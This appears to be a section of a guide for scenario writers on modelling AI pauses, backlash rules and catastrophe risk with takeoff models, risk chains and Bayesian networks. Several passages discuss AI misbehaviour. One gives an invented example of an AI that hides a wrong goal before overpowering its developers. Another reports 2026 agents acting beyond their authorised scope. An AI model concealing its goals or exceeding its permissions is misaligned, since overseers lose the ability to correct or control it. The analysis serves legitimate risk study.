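A hardware tax mostly causes a one-off delay. If a 25% tax leaves total spending unchanged, developers get 20% fewer chips, a loss of 0.1 OOMs. At Davidson's average pace of 0.5 OOMs a year, they recover that in about ten weeks. To delay AI by two years, a tax would have to make chips ten times as expensive if spending stayed the same, though a smaller tax would cause more delay if it also discouraged spending.

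To model a law that protects the jobs of lawyers or judges, GATE's users have to manually cap the share of tasks AI may do. If the law reserves a tenth of all tasks for people, it has no effect on output while AI can do only 30% of tasks, but much later it becomes the main limit on growth. With this law, output in the earlier fixed-capital calculation could rise at most 45-fold.

Some proposals apply to individual companies, which suits the AI Futures Model better. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes several. One option would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. Another would let them use only AI models at least nine months old for AI research. The project estimates that the age limit would slow progress less than the minimum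 shares at first, but more once AI is very capable.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes an illustrative model of a version of the minimum shares, in which the share of computing power for research on more capable AI falls from 50% to 7.7%. Research speed depends on the square root of computing power, so the cut reduces it to about two-fifths of its former level. The time between full coding automation and TED-AI grows from 18 months to 30. This is less than the roughly 45 months that the drop in speed alone would suggest, because the company's total computing power keeps doubling every six months.

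### Working out the delay

To put a pause into a run, the writer has to make six decisions:

1. **The input.** A pause can act on spending, chip production, training runs or the computing power available for research.
2. **The start.** This can be a date or a level of AI ability.
3. **The depth.** Growth can stop or merely slow down.
4. **The length.**
5. **What continues.** Software research often does, because it is hard to police.
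6. **The ending.** Developers may resume where they stopped or catch up quickly.

In Davidson's averages, before any help from AI, effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.5 OOMs a year, of which software contributes 0.14. Suppose a ban stops growth in spending and hardware quality for two years while software research continues. Effective compute grows by 0.28 OOMs over those two years instead of 1.0, a shortfall of 0.72. If growth then returns to its usual pace, later milestones arrive 0.72 / 0.5, or about 1.4, years late.

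The figure for software may be too high. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that progress in algorithms depends on the computing power available for experiments. In their model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of time horizons. Using OpenAI's projections, in which its computing power grows more slowly from about 2028, they find that AI able to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. They tested part of the model on two families of AI models and found that horizons rose fairly steadily with training computation. That test doesn't show whether experiments limit software progress, and they also assume that there is no software intelligence explosion.

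The difference is small for a short pause. If research spending has been growing by 25% a year, all past research adds up to about four years' worth at the current rate, so two more years at that rate raise the total by half. If the returns to software research are 1.25, as in GATE's default settings, software improves by 0.22 OOMs instead of 0.28, and the delay grows from 1.4 to 1.6 years. Over a ten-year pause, however, software would gain about 0.7 OOMs instead of 1.4.

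### How the pause ends

How a pause ends can matter more than anything that happens during it. Each row below assumes a milestone that is two OOMs away when the ban begins and that AI would normally reach in four years. The first two years are the same in every row.

| After two years | Milestone reached after | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Growth resumes at the usual pace | 5.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Developers recover half the lost ground at once | 4.7 years | 0.7 years |
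| Developers recover all of it at once | 4 years | None |
| The ban becomes permanent, and only software improves | 14.3 years | 10.3 years |

The third row is plausible only if the chips already exist. A law against large training runs could let companies keep buying chips, then switch them all to training the day it expires. If the law stopped chip production instead, companies could save their money but would have to wait for factories. Even with full recovery, the ban delays some milestones that AI would normally reach within the two years. Software alone adds only 0.28 OOMs in that time, so any milestone further away than that has to wait until the ban ends.

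In Gan's model, the recovery is gradual. A company that pauses for a year returns with four times the computing power it had when it stopped, and does research twice as fast. By the model's formula, a 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month period delays its end by only five months. If the same pause begins a year in, the delay is nine months, because the company has less time to benefit from its extra chips.

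Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies this idea to the plan Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend in *AI 2040*. Under the plan, America and China agree to stop software progress from about 2030, but the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day in 2040.

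By that arithmetic, even with the collapse in 2033, superintelligence arrives two years later than it otherwise would have, but people lose the year in which they could have seen it coming and reacted. The speeds depend heavily on the factor of five. If it were three, the explosion in 2040 would be about 80 times as fast instead of 600, and would take four or five days.

To prevent this, the plan relies on each country threatening to destroy the other's data centres if it catches the other cheating. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, since it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. Forethought leans towards freezing chip production first and letting software improve slowly, which leaves fewer unused chips to fuel an explosion. However, software is easier to develop in secret, and AI that improves through more computing power may be easier to make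 safe. A writer can change the crisis that follows the treaty's failure by changing which input the treaty freezes.

Scenario writers can also use a model to set the length of a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a deal between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time the rival would need to reach the frozen frontier by cheating falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. As the time to respond shrinks, deterring cheating takes more inspection. After 18.9 months in Gan's example, the inspections cost more than the deal is worth to one of the countries. If inspections cost half as much, the deal lasts until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it never starts.

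Gan assumes the value each country puts on the deal, so a writer shouldn't rely on the exact figures. The mechanism is still useful because it explains how a treaty could fail in its second year even if nobody's opinions have changed. Gan says the pause on frontier development in *AI 2040* lasts five years.

### A planner who sees the ban coming

GATE's planner foresees everything, including any ban the user sets for 2030. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and earns $40 million a year for four years. An investor who expects a ban after two years won't build it, because it would earn only $80 million. An investor who doesn't expect the ban will build it and then have to leave its chips idle. The two scenarios differ before the ban as well as after it, and only the second has idle chips available when the ban ends.

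To make the ban a surprise, the writer has to solve the model twice:

1. Solve it without the ban and keep the results up to the date of the shock.
2. Record the state of the world on that date, including ordinary capital, the stock of chips, hardware and software efficiency, and the largest training run.
3. Solve it again from that state with the ban in place.
4. Join the second run to the first.

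The second run must also keep the constants from the first. If the writer reset them in 2030, software growth would jump back to 70% a year and software would have another four OOMs of room. The restart is worth testing by first solving the second run without the ban, which should closely match the original run. If it doesn't, the cause is a mistake by the writer or an error in the solver.

In the second run, the planner knows when the ban will end, so modeling an unexpected end requires a third run. This procedure probably needs GATE's code, because runs on the web page start in 2025.

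GATE's uncertainty add-on doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the planner uncertain about automation but not about politics. Real investors may be uncertain about both, as Potlogea and Ho suggest, so the possibility of a ban can reduce investment years before one passes, or even if none ever does.

The FTM has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't model anticipation. It calculates each step from the one before, so a writer can change an input on the date of the shock without recalculating the earlier steps. But if a government in the story announces its ban two years ahead, spending in the model doesn't respond until the ban starts. The writer has to adjust spending by hand to show companies cancelling factories or rushing to finish a training run.

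### Backlash as a rule

A writer can impose a shock on a chosen date, regardless of whether AI can do 10% or 60% of tasks by then. Alternatively, the writer can use a rule that makes a restriction more likely as automation, job losses or accidents increase, so its date varies from run to run. The rule can be expressed as a hazard rate, here meaning the probability that a restriction begins in the next year, given that none has begun yet.

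The choice of trigger determines whether takeoff speed affects the chance of a restriction. If governments have a 20% chance each year of restricting AI once it can do 20% of tasks, a slower takeoff makes a restriction more likely because it gives them more years to act. If the chance depends instead on how many *more* tasks AI takes over, the total chance of a restriction is the same at any speed. The table shows the chance of a restriction before full automation under each rule, with both set to give the same chance for a five-year takeoff.

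| Takeoff duration | Chance depends on time passing | Chance depends on further tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 67% |
| 5 years | 67% | 67% |
| 12 years | 93% | 67% |

The first rule suits a public that gradually loses patience, and the second suits one that reacts to each wave of redundancies. If laws take a year to pass, a restriction comes too late in every one-year takeoff under either rule.

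Job losses are a natural trigger for restrictions on AI, but they are hard to calculate reliably. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), unemployment is the result most sensitive to the parameters, and it depends heavily on the assumption about how much displacement turns into unemployment. A scenario might include a rule that adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a restriction for every point of unemployment above 5%. If one reasonable setting gave 6% unemployment and another gave 16%, the rule would add 2 points in the first case and 22 in the second.

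A trigger based on employment could also miss what people are angry about. In *AI 2040*, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, even with the slowdown, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. An employment trigger would therefore produce a revolt almost every year. But the likelihood of a revolt depends on how people feel about living on the scenario's very large Citizen's Dividend, so income may be a better trigger.

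Some proposals and models include a response, though mostly by regulators. The AI Futures Project wants governments to measure AI's abilities and adjust the minimum shares of computing power accordingly. Gan models a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe. A company that reaches the ceiling slows down just enough to stay under it and moves the freed computing power into safety research. A ceiling that causes a 12-month delay under Gan's central assumptions causes a 25-month delay if safety research is half as productive, and a 52-month delay if it is a quarter as productive.

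Public anger is harder to find in the models. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), which models automation and welfare, acknowledges that rising inequality can cause political instability that holds back further automation, but lists this as a limitation because its parameters stay constant during a run. Opinion polls would help only partly in setting the strength of a backlash rule, since a majority can want slower AI for years without getting a law. The strength is a guess for now, so a writer can try a weak version and a strong one, and tell readers if the restriction in the plot appears only with the strong one.

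### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI companies stopped some of their own work after safety incidents:

- OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) aimed at deploying its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By OpenAI's own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.
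- Anthropic (2026), in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.
- In September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause, covering all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) gave a condition for resuming, which was confidence in additional safeguards, rather than a date.

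If effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, stopping all work for two weeks leaves it about 4% lower than it would have been, and stopping for eight weeks leaves it 16% lower. Neither difference would be visible in a model with yearly steps, and the first two pauses covered only part of each company's work. A complete stop of six months would reduce effective compute by 44%, which is enough to notice. But GATE and the FTM treat the world as a single developer, so even then the largest training run would fall behind only if OpenAI's rivals stopped too. Timing also matters, because at five OOMs a year a two-week stop would reduce effective compute by over a third.

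Limits on electricity would affect the curves mostly after a delay. If a state stopped approving grid connections for new data centres, existing chips would keep running and the curves for that year would hardly change. The loss would come later, when the blocked data centres would have opened, and would be smaller if developers built them in another state.

Calls for a slowdown don't change a run until somebody acts on them. *AI 2040* was one of many such calls in 2026. Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, quoted by the AI Futures Project, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes should decide the pace, not any one company. President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's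 *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

It seems better to use separate backlash rules for company pauses, which are fairly common but short and partial, and laws, which are rarer and last longer. A single rule would fit these events badly, because companies stopped work within weeks of an incident, while the government that could have slowed all the American companies at once declined to. The writer can usually add a company pause directly to the plot, but a law that lasts for years needs a new run of the model.

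## Adding alignment failure and catastrophe

In a GATE run, AI does whatever the planner assigns to it. The model carries seven quantities from year to year, such as labour and the stock of chips, but none of them represents an AI's goals, so an AI that works against its users looks the same as one that serves them. The long list of limitations in *GATE* does not include misaligned AI or catastrophe. The model also has no AI that is better than people, which Greenblatt criticised in his review for Epoch AI. This omission removes one of the main reasons to worry about losing control.

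Davidson acknowledges the same gap in the FTM. It can estimate when AI's cognitive output will exceed that of 10 billion people, but not when AI will reach situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and what is happening to it), superhuman deception or the point where "AI kills us all if it's not aligned". He thinks these events may be correlated with ones the model can predict. He also believes that by the time AI can replace all human cognitive work, it could very likely disempower humanity permanently "if it wanted to". A model run can therefore suggest when AI might be able to do this, but the scenario writer has to decide what the AI wants.

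In 2026, AI agents acted outside the scope their developers had authorised, an event for which these models have no variable.

### What a smooth curve leaves out

Every published curve assumes that no such catastrophe occurs. Suppose consumption in a run rises tenfold over 20 years, and AI carries a 2% risk of human extinction each year. Humanity's chance of surviving to year 20 is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, but the curve still shows the full tenfold rise because none of the model's equations can interrupt growth. The curve is therefore not evidence that AI is safe. Nor does a GATE curve show that the risk is worth taking, because GATE's planner optimizes without accounting for it.

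Output is an even worse guide. GATE's labour force grows at a fixed rate whatever AI does. Once digital workers far outnumber human ones on every task, removing all the humans from the equations would hardly reduce GWP.

An ensemble's published percentiles describe the surviving worlds correctly only if every run is equally likely to end in catastrophe. Suppose a fast run and a slow run are equally likely before accounting for catastrophe, but the fast one has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe and the slow one 10%. Among the worlds that survive, 56% are slow.

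In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander compares takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point but still a bad place to ski. He adds that Davidson's report mostly assumes away the concerns of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects a sudden and catastrophic takeoff.

One remedy is to include the bad outcome in the chart. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas did this in 2025, when it charted possible economic paths, including one that ended in extinction. Readers still need a probability for each path to know how seriously to take it.

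### Whether risk belongs in a growth model

Epoch AI left several things out of GATE to keep it solvable, and there is a similar case for leaving out catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) collects expert estimates of the chance that AI leads to doom, which range from 0% to almost 100%. If a growth model included one of these numbers, its curves would depend on a guess that many users reject. If growth and risk are kept separate, people who disagree completely about the danger can still usefully debate the growth assumptions, such as those about chip factories.

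But the separation works only if the risk wouldn't change anyone's decisions. Investment in the FTM follows a fixed rule, so a writer can add a catastrophe afterwards without changing the curves that lead up to it. In GATE, a planner chooses how much to invest, and invests so heavily at the start because full automation is certain to come and, in the model, certain to be good. A planner who thought it might kill everyone would invest less in bringing it forward. Potlogea and Ho's evidence that the world invests too little in AI therefore comes from a calculation that omits the largest possible loss. The case against leaving out the risk seems stronger for GATE, at least for its investment curve.

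### Putting survival into the sum

To include catastrophe in the sum that GATE's planner maximises, a modeller multiplies each year's value by the chance that people are still alive to enjoy it:

sum over time of e^(−βt) × (chance of surviving to t) × (value of consumption at t)

With a constant hazard rate m, the chance of surviving to t is e^(−mt), and multiplying this by the discount weight e^(−βt) gives e^(−(β + m)t). A constant danger that nobody can influence therefore has the same effect on decisions as a higher discount rate. A GATE user could represent a 1% yearly risk of extinction by raising β from 5% to 6%.

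This shortcut fails when AI causes the danger, because the planner could then reduce the risk by building AI more slowly. The planner has to weigh extra consumption against the risk of death, so the modeler must decide how much better life is than death. GATE's formula gives one unit of consumption a value of zero. If death is also valued at zero, measuring consumption in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change how bad extinction is in the model.

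### How much risk a planner would accept

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by a fraction g each year and has a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as:

δ × v ≤ g

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption, so the risk is worth taking. At a 2% risk, the loss is 12%, and society should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

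At the 1% risk, people keep using the AI until growing wealth has raised the value of life from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on risk aversion (η in GATE). If η is 1, society uses the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is one in three. If η is 2, society stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57% and the total chance of extinction is 4%.

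Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk of extinction with a single risk at the start. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that the planner would accept in exchange for a permanent rise in growth from 2% to 10%, for infinite consumption, or for 10% growth with the ordinary death rate halved.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
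|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When risk aversion is above 1, the value of consumption has a ceiling. At 2 or 3, people today are already so close to that ceiling that even infinite wealth would add little. Longer lives add much more because they give people more years to enjoy. With GATE's default of 1.45 and Jones's other settings, his formula gives a limit of about 11% on the existential risk worth accepting for 10% growth.

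Jones also argues that growth and danger probably go together, since an AI able to transform living standards is the kind most likely to threaten humanity. A scenario with explosive growth and negligible risk therefore needs to include a reason for the low risk. His planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. People who think extinction is worse, because it also prevents future generations, would accept less risk than the table shows.

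Growiec and Prettner's planner is far more cautious. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% with growth of 30% after AI takes over. With a discount rate of 3% and risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. (Their text has 0.0028%, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028.) The planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. If the hazard rate kept rising as people got richer, the planner would accept almost no risk.

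Most of the difference from Jones comes from the value placed on life. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that they set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. By Jones's measure, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's value of 6. Redoing their calculation with 6 raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Jones's value is easier to defend because it comes from standard estimates of what people will pay to avoid dying.

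Growiec and Prettner's main conclusion is that even unlikely catastrophes justify spending a lot on AI safety. This doesn't depend on the lower figure. In Jones's simple model, removing a one-off 1% risk of extinction would be worth about 6% of everyone's consumption every year.

### Whether faster progress is more dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, find that speeding up technology usually doesn't raise the overall probability of a catastrophe, even if it raises the hazard rate for a while. If each level of technology carries a certain danger per year, faster progress means fewer years at the dangerous levels. Richer societies also give up more consumption for safety, so risk can rise and then fall, a pattern the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Acceleration can still make a catastrophe more likely overall if policy is extremely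 bad or if the acceleration itself creates danger. The abstract of a later version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), makes the stronger claim that the growth rate that minimises risk "may easily be high".

A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* doubted an earlier version of the model. The hazard rate in that version would apparently stay constant if growth stopped for a thousand years, but the commenter expected it to fall because nobody would be inventing new dangers.

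The later work handles this by separating two kinds of risk, which Goff (2025) explains. A state risk applies for as long as a technology exists, like the risk of nuclear war. A transition risk comes from introducing a technology and disappears once the technology is established, like the risk of switching on a new kind of AI for the first time. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), bringing risky experiments forward doesn't change their total risk unless doing them faster makes each one more dangerous.

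The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the earlier model on different grounds. According to a forum summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he argues that the worst dangers more plausibly come from new technology than from consumption, and that real societies may not follow the best policy even if the model identifies it correctly.

A writer can add a risk of catastrophe to a takeoff run either per year or per OOM. In a five-year takeoff across Davidson's best-guess gap of four OOMs, a risk of 2% a year gives a 9.6% chance of catastrophe (1 − 0.98⁵), and a risk of 2.5% per OOM gives the same chance (1 − 0.975⁴). Like the rules for public backlash, these two rules give different answers if the takeoff is faster or slower. The last column adds a third rule, under which the risk per OOM is proportional to the speed of progress.

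| Takeoff duration | 2% a year | 2.5% per OOM | Risk per OOM rises with speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.5% |
| 5 years | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 10 years | 18.3% | 9.6% | 4.9% |

Depending on the form the writer assumes for the risk of catastrophe, halving the length of the takeoff halves that risk, leaves it unchanged or nearly doubles it. This choice therefore determines whether a faster takeoff is more dangerous before the writer has considered any evidence about AI.

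The choice of rule should depend on how the catastrophe happens. A yearly rate suits a scenario in which an AI is already hostile and waiting for a chance to act. A rate per OOM suits one in which each new generation of AI might turn out misaligned. The third rule suits one in which safety researchers run out of time to test each generation. It seems the most realistic rule for alignment failure, because some tests take months however fast AI improves.

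The 4.9% in the yearly column also includes only the risk during takeoff. If the 2% yearly risk continues after full automation, the chance of catastrophe within ten years is 18.3% whether takeoff lasts two and a half years or ten. A short takeoff is safer under this rule only if AI becomes safer when takeoff ends.

With a fixed risk per OOM, narrowing the effective FLOP gap from four OOMs to two cuts the total risk to 4.9%, even though AI still goes from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. A writer who finds that implausible can instead apply the 2.5% to each additional 20 percentage points of tasks, which gives a total of 9.6% whatever the gap. The rates here are invented, and a structured estimate of risk would be a better source.

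### Failures that people survive

Consumption per person is a poor measure of smaller disasters. Suppose an AI-designed disease kills a tenth of the population before much automation has happened and leaves every machine intact. By GATE's output formula, total output falls by about 7%, but output per survivor rises by about 4% because each person has more machines to work with. A writer who relied on output per person would therefore mistake the effect of the epidemic for modest economic growth.

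Growiec and Prettner describe several other ways for AI to fail. An AI might pursue a goal that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water, or includes something that harms them, such as a new addictive drug. Pollution might build up. People might lose their sense of purpose and, eventually, any influence over what happens. Some of these failures end in extinction, while others leave people alive but permanently powerless. Output could grow throughout, so the writer can't tell from the run when people lose control and has to track something else, such as which decisions people can still reverse.

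AI might also stop working after people have come to depend on it, and a run can supply some numbers for this. Suppose AI does unlimited work on half of all tasks, everyone has moved to the other half, and output is 3.1 times its level before AI, as in the earlier calculation. If all the AI fails, nobody is doing half of the tasks. Because every task is essential in GATE's formula, output drops to zero until people return to those tasks.

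If a tenth of workers go back to the abandoned tasks, output recovers to only 57% of its level before AI, even with every machine intact. It returns to the old level when workers are spread evenly again. The length of the crisis therefore depends on how quickly people can relearn work that nobody has done for years. GATE doesn't cover this relearning. Growiec and Prettner consider a worse version, in which people can't operate the factories that AI has built.

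### Where to put the branch

An alignment failure can have separate dates for its cause, the point when the AI becomes dangerous, and the catastrophe. In an invented example, a training run in 2031 gives an AI the wrong goal, by 2033 the AI is capable enough to overpower its developers, and in 2034 it acts. The good and bad versions of the story can share the same compute and growth curves until 2034, because an AI that hides its goals may work just as well as an aligned one. The writer should still include the cause in the 2031 part of the story. Otherwise the catastrophe looks like bad luck, and readers can't see which decision would have prevented it.

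The most likely date of the catastrophe depends on the hazard rule. Suppose AI crosses the four-OOM gap in five years, gaining 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4 OOMs in successive years. About a fifth of catastrophes happen in the last year if the risk is 2% a year, and about a third if it is 2.5% per OOM.

Growiec and Prettner count political, military and management decisions among the tasks that AI takes over, so they see a fully automated economy as one that AI runs. In GATE, AI can do 100% of tasks while the planner still makes every important choice. A writer using GATE therefore has to decide whether humans are still in charge when automation reaches 100% and, if so, how they keep up with AI that does everything else.

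After the AI acts, the model run no longer describes the bad branch, because its investment decisions are based on the assumption that someone is trying to raise human consumption. Growiec and Prettner keep the limits on production but give the AI a different goal. If that goal doesn't include people, human consumption falls to zero. A writer can do something similar by letting factories and computing power keep growing while their products stop reaching people.

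If the story follows the good branch instead, the note published with the run should state the probability of the bad branch and the rule used to calculate it, such as "9.6%, from an assumed 2.5% per OOM".

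## Using argument maps and causal risk models alongside the simulation

A writer can add a risk such as 2.5% per OOM to a run, but a reader who disagrees with the figure can't tell which of the writer's beliefs to dispute. An argument map lays out the claims a conclusion depends on. A chain of premises also gives each claim a probability and multiplies the probabilities. A causal network is the easiest of these tools to connect to a simulation, because the probability of one event can depend on several others, including how long takeoff lasts.

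### Mapping the argument

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) presents a larger map based on a literature review and discussions with experts. The team divided it into modules, each with its own claims and arrows:

| Module | A question it raises |
|---|---|
| Analogies and prior beliefs | Does human evolution show how quickly intelligence can improve? |
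| Paths to advanced AI | Which technologies could lead to it? |
| Takeoff | Will AI improve itself, and will its abilities jump? |
| Learned optimisation | Could training produce an AI with goals of its own? |
| Safety research | Can people align AI in advance, or correct it later? |
| Failure modes | Does one AI take over, or do people lose control gradually? |

*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes a model built in Analytica, a program for building visual models. Each node stands for a claim or disagreement, and the final output is the likelihood of various failures. An arrow means that information about one claim should change your estimate of another, even if neither causes the other. For example, evidence from human evolution might make a fast takeoff seem more likely, but it wouldn't cause one. A writer therefore can't turn every arrow into an event in the scenario.

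The map is most useful when the writer works backwards from an ending. A story in which one AI defeats every government requires that AI to gain a decisive advantage, while a story about gradual loss of control doesn't. Both require a reason nobody aligned or corrected the AI. A takeoff run can support claims about speed, but the writer has to defend claims about the AI's goals separately.

The project's team expected people to dispute both the claims and the arrows between them. It focused on the map and left most of the numbers for later, so the map shows where a probability belongs but often doesn't supply one. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a 2025 master's thesis, tries to speed up this kind of work by extracting formal probability models from written arguments. That could save a writer a lot of time, but a model extracted from a flawed argument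 would keep its flaws.

### Multiplying the premises

In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known chain of premises about AI risk. It concerns AI systems that have advanced abilities, can plan, and understand their strategic situation. Each probability below is conditional on all the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such AI | 65% |
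| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build AI that doesn't seek power in unintended ways than AI that does but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed AI seeks power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

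The product is about 5%. In a passage quoted in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith says he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. A year later he raised his estimate to over 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report.

The total is very sensitive to small errors in the same direction. The six probabilities have a geometric mean of 61%, and raising it to 68% would double the total.

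Writers can also use the chain to find stories that a single risk figure doesn't show. The first four premises have a 13.5% chance of all being true, and in 60% of those cases humanity doesn't permanently lose power. An AI failure that causes over $1 trillion of damage but leaves people in control therefore has a probability of about 8%, which is higher than the probability of the existential catastrophe.

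Critics think long chains like this understate risk. The commenter on the draft pointed out that a 5% risk implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too high. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objects that Carlsmith's chain traces the steps to catastrophe, when it could trace the steps to a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The choice matters because multiplying probabilities makes the final outcome look unlikely. If safety required six successes, each with a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of failure would be 47%. Lifland notes that Nate Soares had a similar concern.

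One reply is that multiplication itself isn't biased. If each probability is correct given the earlier premises, the product is correct for that route to catastrophe, and an allowance like Carlsmith's can cover the other routes. Whether people estimate the parts better than the whole is a separate question. Jakub Krys of SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, told a critic who would rather ask experts directly about the final outcome that, in SaferAI's experience, experts give better answers in detailed models. But this experience comes from questions about cyberattacks, where experts have real incidents to draw on. For power-seeking AI, it seems sensible to estimate the total both ways and look for the premise responsible for any large difference.

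### Linking events in a network

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from "parent" variables to "child" variables, and each child has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explains that new evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others through these tables, and describes the method as underexplored in AI risk management.

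*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a cyberattack whose later stages can succeed only if the earlier ones do. It also warns that large networks are hard to compute and to fill with numbers. A yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 probabilities, so a writer should probably keep to two or three parents for each event.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine risk models that SaferAI built as Bayesian networks, each for a different type of cyberattack. Each model estimates yearly economic damage from four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. To estimate the chance of success, the model breaks an attack into steps, such as getting into a network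 and running malicious code.

SaferAI first estimated the damage with little or no use of AI. For one attack type, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how each factor would change if AI reached particular scores on two tests of hacking ability. They gave ranges, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. SaferAI also had language models play the experts to cover all nine attack types. Finally, it used a Monte Carlo analysis to estimate the distribution of total damage.

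Small changes in several factors can have a large combined effect. In an invented example, 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage, for a total of $50 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by half, the yearly damage rises about fivefold to $253 million.

In seven of the nine risk models, the AI available at the time increased total risk, and no single factor explained most of the increase. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The language models often predicted smaller increases in those quantities and were less uncertain, especially about more capable AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, so a scenario shouldn't present them as a forecast of damage. The structure of the risk models is more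 useful to a writer, who can show AI helping more groups to attack in one year and helping them to succeed more often in the next.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues intend the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) to work for loss of control as well, but they don't claim it works for harms that spread gradually through society, such as disruption to the labour market. A scenario that includes both cyberattacks and unemployment will therefore probably need a different method for each.

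A simpler alternative is the kind of risk assessment engineers use for nuclear plants. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has assessors trace a danger one step at a time and create a new risk scenario when two dangers could make each other worse. Assessors also record the reasons and evidence for each estimate in a log, which a scenario writer could publish with the story.

### Making takeoff duration a parent

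To connect a takeoff model to a network, the writer can group the model's runs by takeoff duration and give each group its own risk of catastrophe. In Davidson's ensemble, takeoff lasts less than 1.2 years in 20% of runs, between 1.2 and 7.6 years in 60%, and longer in the remaining 20%. The risks in this table are invented.

| Takeoff duration | Share of runs | Risk in this group | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
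|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.2 years | 20% | 30% | 6% | 14% |
| 1.2 to 7.6 years | 60% | 15% | 9% | 51% |
| Over 7.6 years | 20% | 5% | 1% | 19% |
| All runs | 100% | | 16% | 84% |

The 16% applies only to runs that reach full automation by 2100. If a tenth of all runs did not and carried no risk, the risk across all runs would be 14.4%.

For a single central story, the writer should choose a takeoff between 1.2 and 7.6 years with no catastrophe, a combination with a weight of 51%. A story about catastrophe should use the same range, which accounts for 9 of the 16 percentage points of catastrophe risk. A fast takeoff is twice as dangerous in this example but only a third as common. If the story follows one run and then splits into a good and a bad ending, the bad ending has a weight of 15%, the risk for that run's group, rather than the 16% average across all groups.

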